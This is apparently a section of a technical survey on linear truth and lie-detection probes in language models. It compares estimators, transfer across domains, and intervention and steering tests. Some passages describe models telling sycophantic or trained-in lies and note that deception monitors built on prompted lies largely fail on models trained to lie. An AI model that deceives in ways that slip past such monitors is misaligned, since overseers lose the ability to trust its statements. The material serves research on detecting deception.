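One way to improve a probe is to add examples it wrongly flags, known as hard negatives, to its training data. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* (Levy, 2024) found that this worked with logistic regression but not with difference of means.

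Levy began with a probe trained on Mistral-7B's activations for facts and lies. The probe was good at detecting lies the model had been asked to tell, and it often flagged invented answers to unanswerable questions. But it also flagged fiction, correct code and correct answers to simple reasoning problems. Levy concluded that the probe was detecting whether the model was doing something other than recalling facts.

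To correct this, Levy added pairs of a piece of fiction and a lie, and labelled the fiction as honest. Difference of means trained on the combined data could no longer tell lies from facts. The original method, which took the main direction of variation among the differences within pairs, failed in the same way. Logistic regression separated lies from both facts and fiction almost perfectly at a middle layer.

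A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose facts lie at (0, 0), lies at (1, 0) and stories at (1, 4), where the second coordinate reflects a storytelling style. Half of the honest examples are facts and half are stories, so the honest average is (0.5, 2). The difference of means is

$$w = (1,\,0) - (0.5,\,2) = (0.5,\,-2)$$

This direction mostly detects the absence of storytelling. Facts score 0, lies 0.5 and stories −7.5. A threshold halfway between the class averages is about −1.6, so the probe labels every fact a lie. If each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC for lies against facts is only 0.80. Moving the stories further away, to (1, 10), reduces the AUROC to 0.64.

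Logistic regression can use a direction such as (1, −0.5), under which facts score 0, lies score 1 and stories score −1. A threshold of 0.5 then separates lies from facts and stories. LDA also works in this example because it discounts the large variation between facts and stories.

Paired opposites help difference of means because each misleading feature is equally common among true and false statements. Hard negatives add a new feature to only one class, so averaging can't remove it. A builder who wants to keep difference of means should therefore add the new kind of text to both classes in equal amounts.

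The successful repair stopped Levy's logistic probe from flagging fiction, but the probe still flagged correct code and reasoning, which were not in the new training data. The test sets were also small, with 20 prompts for fiction and 20 for factual writing.

### Why the training data can matter more

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between kinds of truth more systematically. They built datasets of five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each. They also built two datasets of lies that don't fit the usual pattern.

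The test of sycophantic lying first recorded Llama-3.3-70B's own answers to science and maths questions. It then repeated the questions with a biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. In the honest examples, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. Both kinds of reply agree with the expert, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

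The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Saying something false then follows the user's instruction, and saying something true counts as the lie.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| definitional truth | empirical truth | 0.99 |
| one of the five truth types | sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
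| sycophantic lying | definitional truth | 0.60 |
| expectation-inverted lying | the five truth types | about 0.28 |

All these probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on data like their training data, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The labels are reversed in expectation-inverted lying, so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 there and a perfect detector of dishonesty would score 1. A score near 0.55 means that the probes tracked neither reliably.

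A single logistic probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, about as well as the best individual probes. The model therefore has directions that work across these domains, but training on one domain didn't find them. This result supports a combination of the preprint's explanations. Ying and colleagues argue that models have truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe trained on one domain learns a blend of general and specific ones.

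But Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on, so its success doesn't show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie. A stricter test would leave a whole domain out of the training data. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of lies. They also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly between tasks.

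The gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods depends partly on how developers train the model. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A builder can't assume that a transfer result for a base model also holds for its chat version. On two Qwen models, the alignment between the probe directions fell after chat training only when the researchers used a stronger regularization penalty, so part of this finding depends on that choice.

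The medical study allows a rough comparison between changing the estimator and changing the training data. Switching to difference of means reduced the average drop in AUROC from a change of style by 0.020. Keeping logistic regression but training on a balanced mix of all four styles raised AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by an average of 0.061. AUROC on clinical notes rose by over 0.12 for two of the four models, while AUROC on textbook prose fell by at most 0.03. However, the mixed probe was trained on clinical notes, whereas difference of means improved results without any new data.

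The textbook-trained probe lost 0.21 AUROC on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, compared with 0.12 on a third set of medical questions. Style does not explain the larger loss, because AUROC stayed at 0.56 when the researchers rewrote 100 of the Indian questions in the style of the training set, keeping the answers fixed. By elimination, they suspect that the way the exam's wrong answers were written caused the loss. A probe can therefore fail on a dataset that looks similar to its training data.

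Deception probes are at least as sensitive to their training data. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that a probe trained with the default prompts of an earlier deception study scored 0.374 on the known facts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. This is below chance, so the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

Most training data for lie-detection probes come from models that lie because a prompt tells them to. *Did You Lie?* also tests detectors on 13 models that were trained to lie. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models' lies than on prompted ones. A monitor that performs well on prompted lies may therefore fail to catch a model that has learned to deceive.

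### Comparing probe directions

If a probe trained on one domain fails on another, the two domains may need different directions. One way to check is to train a probe on each domain and compute the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Ying and colleagues found that this ordinary cosine predicts transfer only moderately well. In a straight-line fit across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56).

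The ordinary cosine counts every direction equally, including those along which activations hardly vary. Two probes can therefore have a strongly negative cosine and still rank examples in nearly the same order. For example, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but if activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second, the second weight has almost no effect on the scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, activations with 8,192 entries varied substantially along fewer than 100 directions, so noise in the weights along the other directions could easily hide a real similarity.

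They therefore weight the comparison by Σ_test, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}},\qquad c_{ij}=w_i^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,w_j$$

Here i and j each stand for probe A or probe B.

This Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98. The two probes in the example have a Mahalanobis cosine similarity of 0.995. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, the measure's R² was always at least 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.01.

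The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If probe B was trained on the test domain and is almost perfect there, its scores closely follow the labels, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must also follow the labels.

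Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind the nearly straight-line relationship to future work, but a Gaussian model already produces one. Suppose the two classes in the test domain are equally common and have the same covariance, and that B is the LDA direction with an AUROC of 0.99. Let r be the correlation between the scores of A and B. The AUROC of A on the test domain is then:

| r | AUROC of A |
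|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

These values lie close to the line 0.5 + r/2, so the high R² comes largely from comparing each probe with one that already works on the test domain.

The measure can't predict a probe's performance on a domain for which no labels exist. It requires the covariance of the test data, which a builder can estimate from unlabelled activations, and direction B, which must be trained on labelled examples from the test domain. With those labels, the builder could measure the AUROC of A directly. The measure still helps explain why a probe failed and which domains share a direction.

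A builder without labels can still use the same formula to compare two existing probes, such as one trained on city statements and one trained on role-play. If both have an AUROC of 0.95 on the new data and their errors are independent, their scores should correlate at about 0.57 when the classes are balanced. A correlation near zero would suggest that at least one probe has failed. The check is much weaker when positives are rare, because with 1% positives the expected correlation is only about 0.05. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that either probe is accurate, since both can share a confound.

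## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can work well on new data even if the model's later layers don't use its direction. Researchers use interventions to test whether they do.

### Adding, removing and swapping

In all three common interventions, the researcher first runs the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer and takes the activation x at a chosen token. Let ŵ be the probe direction scaled to length one, and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference of means.

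The simplest intervention adds a multiple of ŵ to x and then runs the remaining layers. For a truth probe, the researcher adds the direction to the activations for false statements and checks whether the model becomes more likely to call those statements true. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements tests the opposite change.

Removal gives every text the same component along ŵ:

$$x' = x - \hat w\,\big(\hat w\cdot(x-\mu)\big)$$

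where μ is the average activation. If the model relied on that component to tell true statements from false ones, its answers should get worse. If they don't, the model may still hold the same information along other directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the LDA component leaves enough information for a new probe to reach 67% accuracy, while removing the difference-of-means component reduces it to 50%. In a post on erasure, the research group EleutherAI gives a formula that uses the labels. For a yes-or-no concept with balanced classes, it subtracts δ/2 from every positive activation and adds δ/2 to every negative one.

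Swapping needs two prompts, a base and a source. It replaces the base activation's component along ŵ with the source's:

$$x_b' = x_b + \hat w\,\big(\hat w\cdot(x_s-x_b)\big)$$

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a general version of this formula that swaps several perpendicular directions at once. The two prompts determine the size of the change, so there is no step length to choose. But if activations hardly vary along ŵ, the swap has little effect, as happened with the unpenalized birth-year probe.

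### The normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark added and subtracted the direction. Their prompt first labels two translations of Spanish words, "fruta" as "goat" (FALSE) and "carne" as "meat" (TRUE). It then gives a third translation and ends with "This statement is:". They recorded D = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for the model's next word.

Let D₊ and D₋ be the averages of D over true and false statements without any intervention, and D₋* the average over false statements after adding the direction. The normalized indirect effect is

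$$\text{NIE}=\frac{D_-^{*}-D_-}{D_+-D_-}$$

An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing on average. An effect of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. If D averages 0.7 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect is 1.0/1.3 ≈ 0.77. The formula for the change from true to false swaps the two classes.

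An intervention can raise this measure just by damaging the model. If an intervention in this example made the model output neither TRUE nor FALSE, D would be 0 and the effect would be 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46. A random direction of the same length is a useful control, but Marks and Tegmark's comparison doesn't include one. An average effect of 0.5 can mean either that half the statements flipped completely or that every statement moved halfway, so it helps to report the share of answers that changed.

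### Setting the step length

The weights of two probes can have very different lengths, so adding the raw weights would not be a fair comparison. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction until adding it to the average false activation gives the same probe score as the average true activation. The scaled step is

$$\theta=\hat w\,(\hat w\cdot\delta),\qquad \lVert\theta\rVert=\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi$$

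where φ is the angle between the probe direction and the difference of means. This is also the average change from swapping the component between a false base and a true source. For difference of means, the step is δ itself.

Every other probe therefore gets a shorter step, and a probe almost perpendicular to the difference of means gets a very short one. The rule changes each probe's own score by the same amount but changes the activation by different amounts. A researcher can check how much this matters by repeating the comparison with steps of equal length, or by finding the best length for each direction on separate validation data.

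Adding the vector at several layers can also make the total change larger than one step. Marks and Tegmark do this at both tokens around the end of the statement. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so adding a vector at seven consecutive layers can shift the activation at the last layer by about seven times the vector's length, unless the layers in between counteract it.

### The Geometry of Truth interventions

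Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on one kind of text and intervened on Spanish translations. Each cell gives the effect for difference of means first and for logistic regression second:

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| cities and negations | 0.85 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
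| "larger than" | 0.71 / 0.28 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| "larger" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 1.03 / 1.02 |
| likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

On LLaMA-2-13B, difference of means had a much larger effect in every comparison. On the 70B model, most of that advantage disappeared. Averaged over the four truth datasets, the false-to-true effects were 0.68 for difference of means and 0.58 for logistic regression, and the true-to-false effects were 0.97 and 0.99.

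Effects close to 1 are hard to compare, because an answer that has already flipped can't move much further. But the 0.99 for logistic regression trained on cities still matters. Its step was no larger than the difference-of-means step, so step size can't explain why it did better.

Step length may explain part of the gap on the 13B model. Suppose the output responds only in proportion to the component of the step along δ. The ratio of logistic regression's effect to that of difference of means should then be cos²φ, and the observed ratio of 0.13 to 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 66°. With steps of equal length, the ratio would be cos φ, and logistic regression would score about 0.32 instead of 0.13, still less than half the effect of difference of means. The real response is unlikely to be exactly proportional, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the calibration could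 matter.

A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict these effects. Adding "smaller than" statements to the number comparisons made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but on the 13B model it reduced the false-to-true effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

The results for the direction from likely and unlikely text are also puzzling. The paper describes this direction as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions. But for false-to-true changes on the 70B model, its effect of 0.68 was higher than that of three of the four difference-of-means truth directions. Its effect was much weaker for true-to-false changes, at 0.27.

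Marks and Tegmark report effects only for plain translations. These effects may arise because truth and probability correlate strongly in that dataset, so a model could answer correctly by labelling probable text TRUE. Negated translations would help to distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction, because the correlation there is −0.89. If the labelled examples and the test statements were all negated, a probability direction should push answers towards FALSE, while a truth direction should still push them towards TRUE.

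Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the experiment in *MURANO*, a software framework for experiments on model internals. They trained a difference-of-means probe on city statements and their negations, then added its vector at two tokens in layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. The effects were 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. They did not repeat the intervention with logistic regression, so their results confirm that difference of means can change the model's answers but not that it does so better than logistic regression.

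### What a tilted step changes

The tilt that helps LDA classify can make its direction work badly for steering. In the two-dimensional example, with truth along (1, 0) and the nuisance along (0.6, 0.8), adding the difference of means, (2, 0), changes truth by 2 and does not change the nuisance.

The matched step along the LDA direction is about (1.55, −0.84). Written in terms of the two features, this step is

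$$(1.55,\,-0.84)\approx 2.18\,(1,0)-1.04\,(0.6,0.8)$$

The intervention changes truth by slightly more than intended and also lowers the nuisance feature by about one standard deviation. If that feature is formality, the model processes a false statement as both true and unusually informal.

What this does to the output depends on how later layers read the activation. The simplest assumption is that they compute β·x for some fixed vector β. The responses to the two steps are then:

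| Later layers read along β | Response to (2, 0) | Response to (1.55, −0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth direction | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| (1, −0.75), which ignores the nuisance | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| (0.89, −0.48), the LDA direction | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| (1, 3), which responds mostly to the nuisance | 2.00 | −0.96 |

In the last row, the step along the LDA direction lowers a score it was supposed to raise. But the first three rows show only modest differences, so a 28° tilt is not enough to reproduce the large gap on LLaMA-2-13B. A probe fitted in thousands of dimensions can tilt much further and disturb many nuisance features at once.

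### The worst-case argument

Nobody knows β in a real model, and the model may use a concept that only resembles the researcher's, such as "commonly believed" instead of "true". In a separate post, EleutherAI argues that difference of means is the safest choice under this uncertainty. EleutherAI assumes that the model's concept has a linear score β·x + α that predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess.

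Then β·δ > 0. If β·δ were zero or negative, positive examples would not have a higher average score than negative ones. For a convex loss such as the log loss, replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the average loss. Replacing both class averages with one common score cannot increase it either, because the averages were equal or in the wrong order. So some constant guess does at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption.

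Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 can beat a constant guess if its length and threshold are suitable, so the labels rule out only half of all directions. A step along δ raises the score for every remaining β. If the step has any component perpendicular to δ, the score falls for some remaining β that points strongly enough against that component. A step along the difference of means therefore has the best worst-case effect on the score among all steps of a given length.

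For example, the probe along (1, 3) in the last row of the table labels only 62% of statements correctly, but that is better than guessing, so we have to allow for it in the argument.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, since β·δ can be positive but arbitrarily small. It requires the true class averages, so it doesn't hold exactly for a direction estimated from a few hundred examples. It also doesn't apply if later layers respond nonlinearly, as they may after a large step.

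A trained model also probably doesn't use the worst possible β. Good predictions require suppressing interference, so later layers may well read along a direction closer to LDA. If they do, the best step of a fixed length is along LDA, but difference of means still produces 88% of the best response in the two-dimensional example. If later layers read along (1, 3), a step along LDA reverses the effect. This asymmetry favours difference of means when a researcher knows nothing about β, but it is weak evidence once intervention results are available.

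### Earlier evidence from Inference-Time Intervention

Difference of means was a steering method before it became a truth probe. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to make LLaMA-7B answer questions more truthfully. They worked inside the attention modules, each of which contains many heads that process information separately. They trained a linear probe on every head's output and selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted each selected head's output at every new token by

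$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where θ is the steering direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. They called the version that uses the difference of means a mass-mean shift.

Li and colleagues tested the directions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so their main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately:

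| Direction | Best α | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| random | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| contrast-consistent search | 5 | 34.7% | 33.4% |
| probe weights | 15 | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| difference of means | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% |

This comparison avoids the short-step problem because it uses each direction at its own best strength. It also includes a random control, which barely changed the score, so it is good evidence that difference of means steered better than the fitted probe on this model and task. The method sensibly uses fitted probes to decide where to intervene and the difference of means to decide how.

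The difference-of-means shift also changed the model's predictions for ordinary web text more. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe weights. Stronger steering raised the combined score up to a point, then lowered it.

### Steps the model would not take itself

A shift of 20 standard deviations puts a head's output far outside its usual range. The later layers may respond to it in ways they never do on ordinary text, so a change in the model's final output doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction.

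Swapping can fail in a similar way even though it uses real activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a direction can combine two parts. One part varies between inputs but has no effect on the output. The other would affect the output, but activations never vary along it, so the pathway is dormant.

Suppose a model's output equals the second coordinate of its activation, which is (0, 0) for the base input and (4, 0) for the source input. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's doesn't change the output, because the output depends only on the second. Replacing the second coordinate doesn't change it either, because both activations have a 0 there. But replacing the component along (1, 1)/√2 changes the base activation to (2, 2) and raises the output by 2, even though the model normally gives both inputs the same output.

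In this example, replacing the whole activation doesn't change the output, which exposes the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every swap with this replacement. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. So swapping one part can have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest has an opposite effect. Here the rest is the component along (1, −1)/√2, and swapping it changes the output by −2.

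In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they used DAS, the method from the birth-year experiment, to learn a single direction in the final activation for the sentiment of film reviews. Swapping the component along this direction moved the output three times as far as swapping the entire activation. Most of this excess disappeared when they changed the training objective from rewarding larger effects to matching the effect of the whole activation. They conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not, by itself, stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept. How often dormant pathways cause the excess is disputed, and Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a reply by Wu and colleagues that rejects this explanation for one well-known case.

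Probes are less exposed to this problem than DAS because they aren't fitted to maximize the effect of an intervention. Difference of means is somewhat safer still, because if activations never vary along a dormant direction, the class averages can't differ along it, and δ has no component there. A lightly penalized classifier can give large weights to directions along which activations barely vary. Even with difference of means, a very large step along any direction can take an activation outside its normal range.

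### Effects that vary with the behaviour and the example

Most of the evidence so far concerns truth. Bajwa and Poesio extended the test to deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. They used Marks and Tegmark's calibration, so a coefficient of +1 moves the average negative activation as far along the direction as the average positive one. They added each direction over a block of five layers, refitting it at each layer, and measured the normalized indirect effect by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour.

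On new high-stakes conversations, a coefficient of +2 produced effects of 1.34 for difference of means, 0.68 for an attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression. Difference of means also had the largest effect for deception, though it was only 0.046 on one of the two test sets. For sycophancy, the attention probe did best, with 0.77 on new data, while difference of means was erratic and logistic regression stayed near zero. The layers were chosen using difference of means, which may have favoured it. Token pooling may also explain the sycophancy result, since averaging dilutes a signal concentrated at the end of the reply.

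Changing the model's judgement of a transcript did not necessarily change its behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio had another language model rate the steered model's own replies from 1 to 10. On the new high-stakes conversations, the difference-of-means direction raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38, despite an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgements. For sycophancy at +1, the effect on judgements was negative (−0.92), but the sycophancy rating rose from about 1 to 9.42. Much of the steered text was poor, with coherence falling to 4.17 at +1 and 1.00 at +2. These ratings are averages over 24 replies, and nobody checked them against human judgements.

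Reversing the direction is an easy control to run. On one deception test, a coefficient of −2 should have made the model less likely to report deception, but it raised the effect by 0.217 for logistic regression and 0.116 for difference of means. Part of the response to a large step may therefore come from general disruption rather than the property.

The average effect of steering can hide failures on individual examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied difference-of-means steering of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. Steering works on average for many of these behaviours, but on some questions it has little effect or the opposite effect to the one intended.

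Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences. If they all have the same length and every two have a cosine of 0.1, each has a cosine of only about 0.32 with the average. If every two have a cosine of 0.5, that figure rises to about 0.71. Steering was also more reliable when positive and negative training activations were well separated along the vector. A builder can measure both properties before running any intervention.

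Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. A successful intervention is therefore evidence that the model responds to a direction, but not that this direction is the only or best representation of the behaviour.

### Errors in the interventions

An intervention may fail to change the target property, or may change others too. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both errors using separate validation probes. Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes the others. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

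They tested six methods on BERT, an older language model, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other was whether the noun just before the gap was singular or plural. They trained the validation probes on data in which the two properties were independent, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other.

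No method was reliable at every layer, and each traded off completeness against selectivity. Methods that removed the property were far less reliable than methods that changed it to the opposite value. This is a reason to prefer adding or swapping over removal, and to be cautious when a removal has no effect. More reliable interventions also changed the model's answers more, so a weak method can produce a small effect even when the model uses the property.

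The experiment covers one small model and two grammatical properties, and Canby and colleagues did not test a difference-of-means shift. But their check is easy to adopt. After steering for truth, a builder can run validation probes for sentence length, topic and probability on the changed activations to see whether steering also affected those properties.

### A direction that transfers may not steer

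Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, and it detected falsehood in each of them. To test whether the model uses such a general direction, they removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. After removing these general directions, they did the same within each domain to find directions that detected falsehood there and almost nowhere else.

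They then added these directions at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and gave the model 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which means the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong one rose by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, so the relative probability fell by about 7%.

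The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering mostly reinforced answers the model already preferred and did not turn wrong answers into right ones. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely, while the probability of the correct answer stayed about the same.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which fits this explanation. They also raise the possibility that the general direction combines domain-specific directions, and that only those affect the output.

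The test used one model and only factual questions, so the general direction might steer better on a task that involves several kinds of truth. Still, the result clearly shows that the direction that transfers best is not always the best one for steering.
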